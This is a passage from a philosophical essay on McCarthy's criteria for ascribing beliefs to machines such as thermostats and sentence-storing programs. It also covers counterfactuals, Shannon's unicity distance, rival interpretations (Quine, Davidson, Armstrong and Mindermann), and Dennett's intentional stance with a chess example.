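Finally, McCarthy thought we should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state, and that those beliefs should change as little as possible. Suppose that one ascription, B2, includes every belief in another, B1, and some more. If B1 accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B2 accounts for, he would prefer B1.

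If two predicates account for the same behavior and one ascribes only some of the beliefs that the other does, we should prefer the one that ascribes fewer. This keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones. Suppose someone claims that a stone wants to stay where it is and believes that lying still is the way to do it. The two beliefs are consistent, they don't change too fast, and the stone always acts on them. But a predicate that ascribes no beliefs accounts for the stone's behavior equally well, because the stone does nothing. We should therefore count the empty predicate as the good one and conclude that the stone has no beliefs.

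McCarthy claimed this result only for stones "that don't change and don't behave", but real stones warm up in the sun. Suppose someone proposes that a warm stone believes it is warm. Unlike the empty predicate, this one links a change in the stone's state to a change in belief, so the rule about B1 and B2 no longer settles the matter. We would have to say that the link isn't reasonable, perhaps because the stone never uses the supposed belief for anything. That seems right, but it relies on our judgement as well as on the formal rule.

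McCarthy also preferred a belief predicate that works for a whole family of machines to one that works for a single machine. He did not say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict. For example, adding obvious consequences makes a set of beliefs larger, but a smaller set is more economical. In a draft of April 1976, which already contained all seven criteria, McCarthy called the definition "deliberately imprecise". In that draft and in the 1979 paper, he expected that further thought would make the criteria somewhat more precise, but held that they should stay rather vague because we want to ascribe belief in a family of cases. However, a designer needs precise axioms for beliefs in any particular program that reasons about them.

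None of the seven criteria requires beliefs to be true. A bank that wants to correct a false belief in its system must first be able to say that the system has one. According to *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, designers still try to make a robot's beliefs about the world as accurate as possible, and the robot must distinguish appearance from reality so that it doesn't always believe what it sees. Unlike the seven criteria, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes accuracy among its requirements for finding beliefs inside language models, along with coherence, use and uniformity across different subjects. Its requirements apply to representations inside the model, whereas a machine can meet McCarthy's criteria for having a belief without representing it as a sentence.

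### The thermostat

McCarthy tried out his criteria on a simple thermostat. It turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and leaves it alone in between. The simplest belief predicate ascribes only three possible beliefs to the thermostat. When it is set to 20°C, it counts as believing that the room is too cold at 19°C or below, too hot at 21°C or above, and OK in between.

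| Temperature at the thermostat | Belief ascribed | Signal to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or lower | "The room is too cold" | Turn the heat on |
| Between 19°C and 21°C | "The room is OK" | None; the heat stays as it was |
| 21°C or higher | "The room is too hot" | Turn the heat off |

The thermostat also has the goal "The room should be OK", whatever the temperature.

The thermostat's beliefs come from observation and change as the room warms or cools. It receives no messages that change its beliefs, and it does no reasoning. Acting on its beliefs serves its goal, since heating a cold room makes it OK. Its signals to the furnace are commands, so it makes no assertions to compare with its beliefs. McCarthy said that the beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. A simpler reason is that the thermostat has only one of its three beliefs at a time.

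The criterion about obvious consequences is harder to meet. A thermostat that believes the room is too cold should also believe that it isn't too hot, but the predicate doesn't ascribe this second belief. We are free to choose the language, so we can avoid the problem by choosing one that contains only the three sentences and the goal. The thermostat then meets the criterion only because the language can express so few beliefs.

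The designer ascribes no beliefs beyond those needed to explain the machine's behavior. McCarthy remarked that the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. At 20°C the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming up or cooling down, but the thermostat sends no signal in either case, so a belief about the heat would explain nothing. The thermostat also doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot. McCarthy added that it need not understand the concept of "too cold". Our sentence "The room is too cold" has a subject and a judgement about it, but the thermostat has no such structure.

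McCarthy also described a slightly richer predicate, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which predicate was better, but said he would ascribe beliefs about the temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer. Suppose the room is at 20°C but the thermometer reads 17°C. With the richer predicate, we can say that the thermostat is wrong about the temperature but right about what it should be, so a repairer would check the thermometer and leave the setting alone.

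The dial provides another reason to prefer the richer predicate. Suppose the room is at 18°C and someone turns the setting down from 20°C to 18°C. Under the simple predicate, the thermostat stops believing that the room is too cold and starts believing that it is OK, although it has observed nothing new about the room. Under the richer one, it still believes that the room is at 18°C, and the person turning the dial has told it that the temperature should be 18°C. This is a more reasonable way for beliefs to change. The richer predicate is more complex, though, and someone who never touches the dial doesn't need it.

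McCarthy then considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, so that its beliefs no longer help it to achieve its goal. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this could help someone fix it. If the thermostat registers the cold but the furnace doesn't come on, the repairer should look at the wiring. McCarthy justified ascribing this knowledge by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. When we call the device a thermostat, we describe it by what it would do if someone reconnected it. The preference for predicates that cover a family of machines also supports him, because the rule that works for every intact thermostat of this model gives a sensible answer for the broken one.

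McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs has only "modest intellectual benefit" in this case. The main benefit appears when we consider all possible thermostats. One may sense temperature with a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and another with an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs describe both. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he said we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief if we had only thermostats to think about, just as we wouldn't bother with the concept of number if we only wanted to think about zero and one.

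McCarthy noted in a 1999 chapter that ascribing a few beliefs to thermostats had led to controversy, and the philosopher John Searle was among those who objected. *Ascriptionism* urges people to study the centre of a concept's domain, where almost everyone agrees on what to say, rather than its boundaries, so by McCarthy's own advice the controversy was unlikely to be productive. The thermostat is useful for showing how the criteria work because it has so few states, but it is a poor test of whether they capture what people mean by belief.

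### Programs that store sentences

A better test is a program whose designer has explicitly given it beliefs. McCarthy proposed such a program in 1959. It stores information as sentences in a logical language, draws inferences from them, and does what it concludes will advance its goals. It may also hold other kinds of data, such as a camera view stored both as an array of 512 by 512 points, with three colour intensities for each, and as a list of the objects in view. Its sentences describe what these data represent. It gets new sentences by inference, by computing on the data, and by interpreting inputs as messages.

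These sources almost exactly match those in McCarthy's criteria, and the program acts on its sentences as the criteria describe. So we would expect β to favour the predicate that counts the sentences stored in the program's memory as its beliefs. McCarthy wrote that he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if someone showed that an entirely different set of beliefs fit his definition equally well or better.

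What a machine believes depends on how its program uses the sentences it stores. Suppose a programmer writes a heating controller that can store a sentence labelled TOO-COLD, but mistakenly connects the sensor so that the controller stores this sentence when the room is hot. She makes a matching mistake in the rule that uses the sentence, so that storing TOO-COLD turns the heat off. The two mistakes cancel out and the room stays comfortable. McCarthy's criteria favour saying that the controller believes the room is too hot whenever it stores TOO-COLD, since that is what it has observed and what it acts on. This is right despite the label, which only shows what the programmer intended the sentence to mean.

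A stored sentence may also have no effect. If a trip planner's memory contains "The museum is closed on Mondays" but no part of the program ever uses that sentence, the planner will keep sending people to the museum on Mondays. Economy is a reason not to ascribe the belief to the planner, even though the sentence is in its memory.

McCarthy would be right to be embarrassed if a program acquired and used its sentences just as their ordinary meanings suggest, but different sentences still met the seven criteria better. He didn't prove that this can't happen, though he didn't expect radically different ascriptions to do equally well for systems of practical interest. His example of the platinum bar suggests that he would respond by changing the criteria. Physicists changed their definition of length because they were surer of what length is than of any procedure for measuring it. Likewise, someone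 who had watched such a program read, infer and act on its sentences would be surer that it believes them than that the criteria are correct.

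## How exact can a statement about a machine's beliefs be?

McCarthy's criteria for a good belief predicate leave room for judgement, and sharper criteria would still leave some. The concept of belief may not apply to a machine in every state. Several belief predicates may also meet the criteria equally well but ascribe different beliefs.

### Approximate theories

McCarthy proposed that concepts such as belief and intention have a definite meaning only inside an approximate theory, a simplified theory of some part of the world. Most scientific concepts also get their meaning from theories, but he thought a common-sense concept depends more heavily on its theory, because it means nothing outside that theory and "cannot be defined with more precision than the theory permits".

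He imagined a detailed theory T, which describes the world by a state s, and an approximating theory T′, which describes it by a simpler state s′. For a bank, s might be the full contents of the computer's memory, while s′ records only that the system believes a customer has £40 and wants to pay out no more than the balance. The predicate atp(s,T′) means that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s, and corr(s,s′) means that s′ is the simpler state corresponding to s. McCarthy required a corresponding state wherever T′ is applicable:

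∀s (atp(s,T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s,s′))

Certain functions of the two states must also agree. If s corresponds to s′, then f1(s) = f1′(s′). For example, f1 might be the amount the cash machine pays when the customer asks for £20. That amount should be the same whether we work it out from the contents of memory or from the system's beliefs and goal.

T′ is approximate because it covers only some functions of the state, and only when atp is true. McCarthy considered the physics idea of approximation, in which a theory gives slightly wrong numbers, misleading here. Suppose the computer changes a balance from 199 to 200 one digit at a time, so that the record briefly reads 299. Nobody would say that the system believes for a microsecond that the customer has £299. T′ doesn't apply at that moment, and there is no fact about what the system believes.

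T′ may also contain functions that don't correspond to anything in T, such as what the machine would have done if it had believed that the customer had £240. Many memory states contain a balance of £240, and they differ in what they record about where the money came from. We could pick one, but the choice would seem arbitrary, because people ask the question only while thinking in terms of T′.

### Counterfactuals and the fallen skier

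A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. McCarthy's abstract example is a theory in which three quantities, x, y and z, determine a fourth by the rule u = f(x,y,z). Suppose x, y and z are all 1, f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Then u is 3, and within the theory it is true that if x were 2, u would be 5. The theory treats its quantities as separate components (a "Cartesian product"), so "if x were 2" means changing x and keeping y and z at 1.

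Outside the theory, someone could object that if x were 2, y would be 3, so u might not be 5. Suppose x is a customer's balance and y is the amount he requests. An engineer says the machine would have paid him if his balance had been £240. Her colleague replies that with that balance he would have requested £300, and the machine would still have refused. The engineer is right within a theory that varies the balance separately from the request.

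McCarthy's everyday example was a ski instructor who says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees on a turn. Another instructor replies that the student fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy argued that they can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and that their decision may be rigorous within this theory. *Ascribing mental qualities* (McCarthy, 1987), a set of notes for a talk, describes the skier in this theory as a stick figure whose joint movements are inputs from outside. The instructors can therefore vary the bend of the knees without asking what in the student's brain would have caused it. Facts about the slope still matter, so the first instructor would be wrong if the film showed that the student hit a tree root.

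David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) offers the best-known alternative. Roughly, a counterfactual is true on Lewis's account if its second part is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which its first part is true. To apply this to the skier, we need to decide which worlds where the student's knees were bent are most like ours, including how far the student's intentions and the preceding second may differ from the actual ones. McCarthy pointed out that the instructors don't imagine such worlds. He thought his own treatment might be better because it gives counterfactuals definite truth values within a theory, which other evidence can support as a whole.

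A drawback of McCarthy's treatment is that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the theory as well as on the world. If the instructors had learned incompatible theories of skiing, the film might not settle their argument, and they would first have to decide which theory was better. McCarthy considered removing this dependence by always using the best theory that fits the facts. He rejected the idea because the truth of a remark about knees would then depend on much of what the instructors had read and experienced. He also admitted that his understanding of Lewis's approach was incomplete.

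### Free and deliberate actions

McCarthy needed counterfactuals to say what a machine does deliberately. He wanted to call an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He defined free action similarly, within a theory in which beings do what they believe will advance their goals. There, a belief of the form "I should do X now" triggers the action, and the action is free if the machine would not have done X had it instead believed "I shouldn't do X now".

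Suppose a cash machine refuses a customer because it concludes that it should. The refusal was free if the opposite conclusion would have led the machine to pay. It was not free if the notes had jammed, since the customer would then have got nothing whatever the machine concluded. To apply this test, we need a theory in which we can change the machine's conclusion and keep its other beliefs, including the belief that the customer has only £40. We don't need to find a state of the computer's memory in which only the conclusion is different.

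McCarthy and Hayes had defined "can" for systems of connected automata. One automaton can put another into a certain state if some sequence of output signals would have that effect, even if the signals it actually sends don't. This definition allows a deterministic machine to act freely. In the draft *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, McCarthy (1989) considered a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. If the robot reasoned that it is deterministic and so can do only what it is fated to do, it could not compare its options. It should instead conclude that it can paint them in either order, and start with the ceiling to avoid getting paint on its feet.

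However, the definition doesn't account for coercion. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint believes that she should, and wouldn't do it if she believed she shouldn't, so by this definition she acts freely. McCarthy granted that his account of free will was incomplete, since moralists also want to know when to praise or blame someone for a choice. He hoped to separate the technical question of whether an action is free relative to a given theory from the controversial question of whether to accept that theory.

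### Where the theory stops applying

McCarthy (1977) wrote in a draft that a counterfactual can be meaningful if nobody examines it too closely, but that its meaning seems to "disintegrate" outside the approximate theory. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy (1979) complained of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a rule for applying a concept in every possible state of the world. He thought that when no such rule exists, philosophers often wrongly conclude that the concept is meaningless even in ordinary use.

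McCarthy's model of a better attitude was the data sheet for a flip-flop, an electronic component that stores one bit. In notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) listed conditions that such a sheet might contain. For example, exactly one of the two inputs must be on when the clock signal arrives, and both must hold steady until the signal ends. If an engineer breaks these rules, the manufacturer doesn't guarantee what the component will do, or even that two units will do the same thing. Engineers still build reliable computers from flip-flops.

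McCarthy applied this idea to one of Dennett's puzzles. Tom carves his initials on the men's room wall in a pizza parlor. His friends then drug him and move him to another branch of the same chain, where he wakes up. Does he have a true belief about the first men's room or a false belief about the second? McCarthy replied that the question breaks the "design rules" for saying what a belief is about. We could extend the concept to cover Tom's case, but its ordinary use doesn't tell us how.

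This reply would be more convincing if McCarthy had listed the conditions under which his atp is true for theories of belief. Without such a list, a defender of a bad ascription could say that any awkward case falls outside the conditions. McCarthy suggested that a robot's manufacturer could supply them and guarantee that, when they hold, treating certain of the robot's beliefs as being about particular things won't cause the robot to fail at its goals.

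### Solving for beliefs as if they were a cipher

Even when the concept of belief applies to a machine, more than one belief predicate may be good. By McCarthy's rule, the machine believes only what all the reasonably good ones ascribe to it. For example, when a thermostat's dial is at 20°C and the room is at 18°C, both the simple and the richer predicate can include the belief that the room is too cold. In the richer one, this belief is an obvious consequence of the two temperatures. Only the richer one includes the belief that the room is at 18°C, so under the rule the thermostat doesn't believe that.

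The rule would leave very little if good predicates often differed widely. McCarthy expected that they would not, and compared finding a belief predicate to solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses a cipher that turns a plausible message into the text in front of her. She doesn't prove that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short. The second-order definition β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher, and a belief predicate B to a particular cipher.

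Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1949 how long a cryptogram must be to have only one solution. This length is the unicity distance, and McCarthy noted a formula for it in his draft review without developing it:

U = (log₂ K) / R

K is the number of possible keys, and R is the redundancy of the language per letter. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout, so K is 26 × 25 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Specifying the key takes log₂ K bits, which is 88.4.

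If all sequences of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, because readers can often guess the next letter from the preceding ones. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy. If a wrong key produces random letters, the chance that n of them make sense is about 2 to the power of −3.2n. The expected number of wrong keys that produce a sensible message is therefore about 2 to the power of (88.4 − 3.2n). This falls below one when n exceeds 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters.

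In a draft letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) used Shannon's result against philosophers who imagine a chemistry book that is also a novel in another language. He thought such a book about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules rushed away from his nose. He concluded that "reasonably elaborate robots" would have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

He also offered two cryptograms with double solutions. One is "Le prisonnier est mort. Il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead. He said nothing"). The M occurs nowhere else, so it could equally be an F, which makes the prisoner strong ("fort") instead of dead. The message has 30 letters, slightly more than the unicity distance for English. The other is a remark attributed to the humorist Don Marquis, "An optimist is a guy that hasn't much experience". It has 39 letters, but "guy" could also be "lug". Shannon's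 estimate doesn't exclude these cases because a key that is wrong about one or two letters leaves the rest of the message readable instead of producing random text. McCarthy described some ambiguities as minor details, but the one about the prisoner changes the meaning of the message substantially.

To apply the formula to machines, we would need to know K, the number of candidate belief predicates, which we could count only after fixing the language in which we state the beliefs. We would also need R, which here would measure how quickly further observations expose a wrong predicate. McCarthy's criteria would have to be exact enough for us to work out what share of a machine's possible histories each predicate makes look reasonable. We would also have to check that wrong predicates fail more or less at random, as most wrong keys do. McCarthy gave no figures for any of this, so the comparison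 gives us reason to expect few rival interpretations but doesn't let us calculate that there are none.

### The reversed thermostat

A very simple thermostat shows what can go wrong. It calls for heat when the room is cold and stops when the room is warm. We describe it with two possible beliefs, "The room is cold" and "The room is warm", and give it one of two goals, that the room be cold or that it be warm. We assume that it calls for heat exactly when its belief doesn't match its goal. The following two interpretations then fit all of its behaviour.

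| Actual room | Signal | Belief if the goal is a warm room | Belief if the goal is a cold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Calls for heat | "The room is cold" | "The room is warm" |
| Warm | No call | "The room is warm" | "The room is cold" |

In the reversed interpretation, the thermostat is always wrong about the room and always wants the opposite of what it brings about. Two possible beliefs for a cold room, two for a warm room, and two possible goals give eight candidate interpretations. Seeing the thermostat call for heat in a cold room eliminates four, and seeing it stop in a warm room eliminates two more. Further observation never eliminates either of the remaining two, because the thermostat only repeats the same behavior, whereas a longer cryptogram provides new evidence.

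Under McCarthy's rule, the thermostat would then have no beliefs about the room, because the two interpretations disagree in both conditions. Most of his criteria don't help us choose between them, since both sets of beliefs are consistent, equally economical and explain the signals equally well. If we also ascribe a belief about what the furnace does, the reversed interpretation can include the belief that calling for heat cools the room.

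The reversed interpretation violates the criterion that beliefs should change in a reasonable way, and in particular that some should be observations. A sensor that registers cold should not produce the belief that the room is warm. A critic could object that the reversed belief is just as informative about the temperature, since it changes whenever the temperature does. To answer this, we have to add that working sensors normally produce true beliefs. We could still ascribe a false belief to a thermostat with a faulty thermometer, but that addition goes beyond McCarthy's list, which doesn't require beliefs to be true.

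McCarthy told Dennett that rival interpretations arise only when a problem has some symmetry, and the thermostat problem has an exact symmetry between cold and warm. Reversed interpretations are harder to defend for more elaborate machines. If the thermostat displayed the word "COLD" in a cold room, someone defending the reversed interpretation would have to say that it was lying or that the word meant "warm". They would need another such excuse for each new connection between the machine and the world.

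### Simplicity and irrational agents

Preferring simple interpretations might exclude strange ones. McCarthy suggested something like this when he wrote that "the cryptographer abetted by Kolmogorov and Chaitin" could assure a doubter that a second predictive interpretation was very unlikely. The mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin measured the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

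Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved that simplicity in this sense is not enough to infer what an irrational agent wants. They divided an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and need not be rational. A man who leaves home late every morning and misses his bus may want to catch it and plan badly, or he may want to do exactly what he does and plan perfectly. He may also want nothing and act purely from routine, or want the opposite of what he does and plan as badly as possible.

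We learn nothing useful about him from the last three interpretations, but they are almost as simple as any interpretation can be. Any planner and reward function that fit his behaviour can generate it, so a description of them can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of these three interpretations. For instance, we can add that he wants to do whatever the description specifies. So even if we knew everything about his behaviour and preferred simpler interpretations, we couldn't work out what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need further assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour, and that we can't get those assumptions from observing the behaviour alone.

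McCarthy's criteria include some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and the record of behaviour, and these make some interpretations better than others. He asked that a machine do what it believes will achieve its goals, which counts against interpretations in which it wants nothing or always plans as badly as possible. But an interpretation in which the machine wants to do exactly what it does passes this test easily. McCarthy's preference for predicates that apply to a whole family of machines is more useful, because a goal copied from one machine's behaviour won't fit another machine that behaves differently. He made a related point about a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. Saying that the frog wants to satisfy its hunger explains more about it than saying that it wants to eat dark objects and has succeeded.

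### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's thermometer

McCarthy's cryptographer assumes that someone wrote a message before enciphering it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied that a person's words always have something comparable behind them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and agrees to the word when the translator points at other rabbits but not at an owl. She writes down "rabbit". But a part still attached to a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so "undetached rabbit part" fits the evidence equally well.

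*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine's view that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has a determinate answer only as far as people's dispositions to speak settle it. If those dispositions fit two different translations, neither is the right one. Quine's claim was therefore not that a right translation exists but is hard to discover.

Shannon's estimate is a weak reply to Quine, because "undetached rabbit part" changes the translation systematically, unlike a random wrong key, and the translator can compensate by adjusting other words, such as the one she translates as "same". McCarthy also argued that if radically different ascriptions of belief were equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. The absence of such ambiguities is evidence against rival ascriptions that lead us to expect different behaviour, but not against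 Quine's, which fit the same behaviour and so would never cause a misunderstanding.

Donald Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but thought this fairly harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The air can be both 32°F and 0°C without contradiction, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. On this view, two interpreters may use different sentences to describe the same facts about what someone thinks.

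### Dennett's "Real Patterns"

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that Davidson's comparison of interpretations to temperature scales makes the problem look too easy. Two good interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions, which never happens with two temperature scales.

Dennett began with a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating between ten black and ten white to make five black bars, and then adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than such a list, whether or not anyone can find that description. Here, one can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions. If each dot has a 1% chance of being wrong, the exceptions take about 73 bits on average with the most efficient code. At 25% they take about 730 bits, still fewer than 900. At 50% they take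 the full 900, so no pattern is left.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones, who sees simple bars with many errors, and Brown, who has found some order in what Jones calls errors. Brown's pattern is harder to use but more accurate. If they bet on the next dot and allow for their own error rates, both can get rich. Jones may do better, because his simpler pattern lets him place more bets.

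Dennett then had Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but sometimes predict different actions. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that if both have equally good records in the long run, and neither can improve by studying the failures, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

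Not every interpretation can be saved this way. Suppose someone says Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, so she didn't believe the gun was loaded. They then have to invent a reason for her to think that. Dennett thought such a chain of excuses can show that an interpretation is wrong. The reversed thermostat would need a similar chain once it had a display.

Dennett had also described two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He said the question of which program it is really running has no answer. An engineer could check the specification of a bank's system to learn which outputs its designers intended. This would settle what counts as a fault for the bank's purposes, but it would not show what the system believes if the system doesn't follow the specification.

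*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* questions whether Dennett needs Quine's thesis, arguing that it has almost nothing to do with his serious interests. An interpretation of Ella can be useful even if it has no equally good rival. Dennett argued only that such rivals are possible, and McCarthy only that they are rare, so both could be right.

McCarthy's rule gives an answer even when interpretations conflict. If Brown's and Jones's interpretations are both reasonably good, Ella believes whatever both ascribe to her and has no belief where they differ. But the beliefs they share may not be enough to explain what she does. Brown explains her death by a belief that Jones doesn't ascribe to her, so under McCarthy's rule we can't use that explanation.

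## How does Dennett's intentional stance predict behaviour?

"Real Patterns" compares interpretations that people already have, such as Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella. In two earlier papers, Dennett explained how to arrive at an interpretation. In "Intentional Systems" he distinguished three ways of predicting what a machine will do, and in "True Believers" he gave rules for working out what it believes and wants.

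### The alarm clock and the chess computer

In "True Believers", Dennett observed that a woman can usually glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring. She takes the design stance by assuming that its makers designed it to keep time and to ring when it appears to be set to ring, and she doesn't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance won't help someone who wants to know what the clock will do after he pumps it full of liquid helium. He has to take the physical stance and work out the result from the clock's materials, the helium and the laws of physics.

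We can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance, because it involves no assumptions about what a machine is for. In 1971, Dennett noted that people usually adopt this stance with machines when the trouble is easy to locate, for instance when a computer isn't plugged in. In principle, one could predict a chess computer's next move this way, by tracing the energy of the opponent's input through the circuits until the computer prints its reply. Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor" because a computer has so many physical variables.

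We take the intentional stance towards a chess computer when we predict its move by working out which move would be most rational, given its goals, the rules of chess and its information about the game. That information might include facts about the opponent, such as his inability to see four moves ahead. We could instead take the design stance and predict the move by following the computer's program. We can do this in more or less detail, treating the computer's parts as routines that generate strategies and test their consequences, as units that multiply and divide, or as transistors and switches. But Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way, so an opponent does better to take the intentional stance.

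The design stance saves work because we assume that nothing is broken. The intentional stance saves more because we also assume that the design is good, so a prediction can fail if the programmer overlooked something. A prediction can fail even when a chess computer plays perfectly. Several moves may be equally good, or the opponent making the prediction may be wrong about what information the computer has or may not be a strong enough player to find the best move.

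According to Dennett, when a prediction about a person or machine fails, we first reconsider what they know and want, and only then question their rationality. If they are too irrational to predict this way, we fall back on the design stance and rely on patterns we have noticed in their responses. If a machine is broken, we fall back on the physical stance. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against a chess computer, the design stance when she improves its program and the physical stance when she repairs it.

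### The rules of attribution

"True Believers" describes the intentional stance as a procedure. We treat something as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett claimed that a little reasoning yields a definite prediction in many cases but not all.

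Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience so far has made available. Someone sitting in a room could easily learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but it doesn't interest him, so we don't ascribe a belief about it. If he watched someone load a gun, we do ascribe the belief that the gun is loaded, and we would need an extraordinary story to accept that he didn't know. Dennett admitted that the rule yields slightly too many beliefs, since people forget even important things, and that it leaves out false ones.

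Dennett held that each false belief needs a special history, made up mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man may falsely believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. Or he may believe something false because a clever friend told him so and he correctly believes that the friend didn't mean to deceive him. Dennett doubted that anyone could count a person's beliefs, but guessed that the main rule would cover at least nine-tenths of them.

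This rule also excludes the reversed interpretation of the thermostat, because it ascribes a false belief in every condition and gives no history for any of those beliefs. McCarthy's criteria could exclude it only with the added assumption that the sensors work.

The rule for desires is to ascribe those the system ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food, comfort, entertainment, the absence of pain and having children. We then add desires for whatever a person believes to be the best means to these ends. A desire that harms him needs a special explanation, as a false belief does. Dennett added that people who can speak have far more specific desires, because nobody could ascribe to a silent man a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But ordering a meal also forces people to be more precise than their desires were. Dennett thought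 that putting beliefs into words has the same effect, and that this misleads people into picturing beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

To estimate how rational a system is, we start by assuming that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then lower our estimate as we observe mistakes. In practice, we need only the consequences that matter to what the system is about to do. In Dennett's example from 1971, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right. We predict that the mouse will go right, assuming that it gets from "there is a cat to the left" to "I had better not go left". Our prediction is the same whether we ascribe to the mouse a belief connecting the two or a habit of inferring the second from the first.

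Suppose an animal draws a certain kind of conclusion about cats but not about owls. We can replace the general rule of inference we ascribed to it with a separate rule for each subject. As these exceptions accumulate, prediction becomes more cumbersome, until we are working from the design stance.

### A knight guarded by a pawn

One of Dennett's examples in "True Believers" is a chess computer that won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. We can apply his rules to a position of this kind. The computer, playing White, has its king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. You have your king on g8, a knight on d5 and pawns on e6, f7, g7 and h7. It is the computer's turn, and one of its 17 legal moves is to take your knight with its rook.

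By the rule for beliefs, the computer believes that the pieces are where they are and that your pawn on e6 guards the knight. It has no beliefs about the colour of the table, which its inputs don't reveal and which doesn't matter to the game. By the rule for desires, it wants to win, and therefore wants to avoid giving up a rook for a knight, which is worth less. If it is rational, it will work out that your pawn would take the rook if the rook took the knight, so we predict that it won't take the knight.

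We can't tell from the rules which of the other 16 moves it will make, though it will probably move the rook to a1, b1 or c1, because each of these moves threatens checkmate. Dennett accepted this kind of imprecision. He estimated that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so even a prediction that doesn't single out one move eliminates most of the legal ones.

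Now suppose that the computer takes the knight. It may know something that you have missed, so you check the position again. Or it may have a false belief. If you moved your pawn from e7 to e6 and the operator typed in a different pawn move, the computer would believe that the pawn is still on e7, where it doesn't guard the knight. The typing error gives this belief the kind of history that Dennett requires. The computer might also have a different goal from the one you assumed, for example if someone has set it to let beginners win. If none of these explanations works, you may conclude that the program looks only at its own next move and never considers your reply. You would then lower your estimate of its rationality, and could expect it to take guarded pieces in future.

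### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this procedure, and he counted every such system as a believer. He applied the procedure to people, mice and chess computers, but also to clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning. He declined to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we only treat as if they did, because he thought the task would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision.

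Dennett himself raised the objection that the intentional stance makes everything count as a believer. His example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will stay put. Dennett replied that we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

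This reply seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer can predict a simple thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, while someone who knows less about machines may find the beliefs helpful. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised the same problem by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. If the lectern has no beliefs because we don't need them to predict it, people would apparently have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

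Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world, even if all their predictions were correct. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But they don't know that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or that a different broker could have placed it, with almost the same effect on the market.

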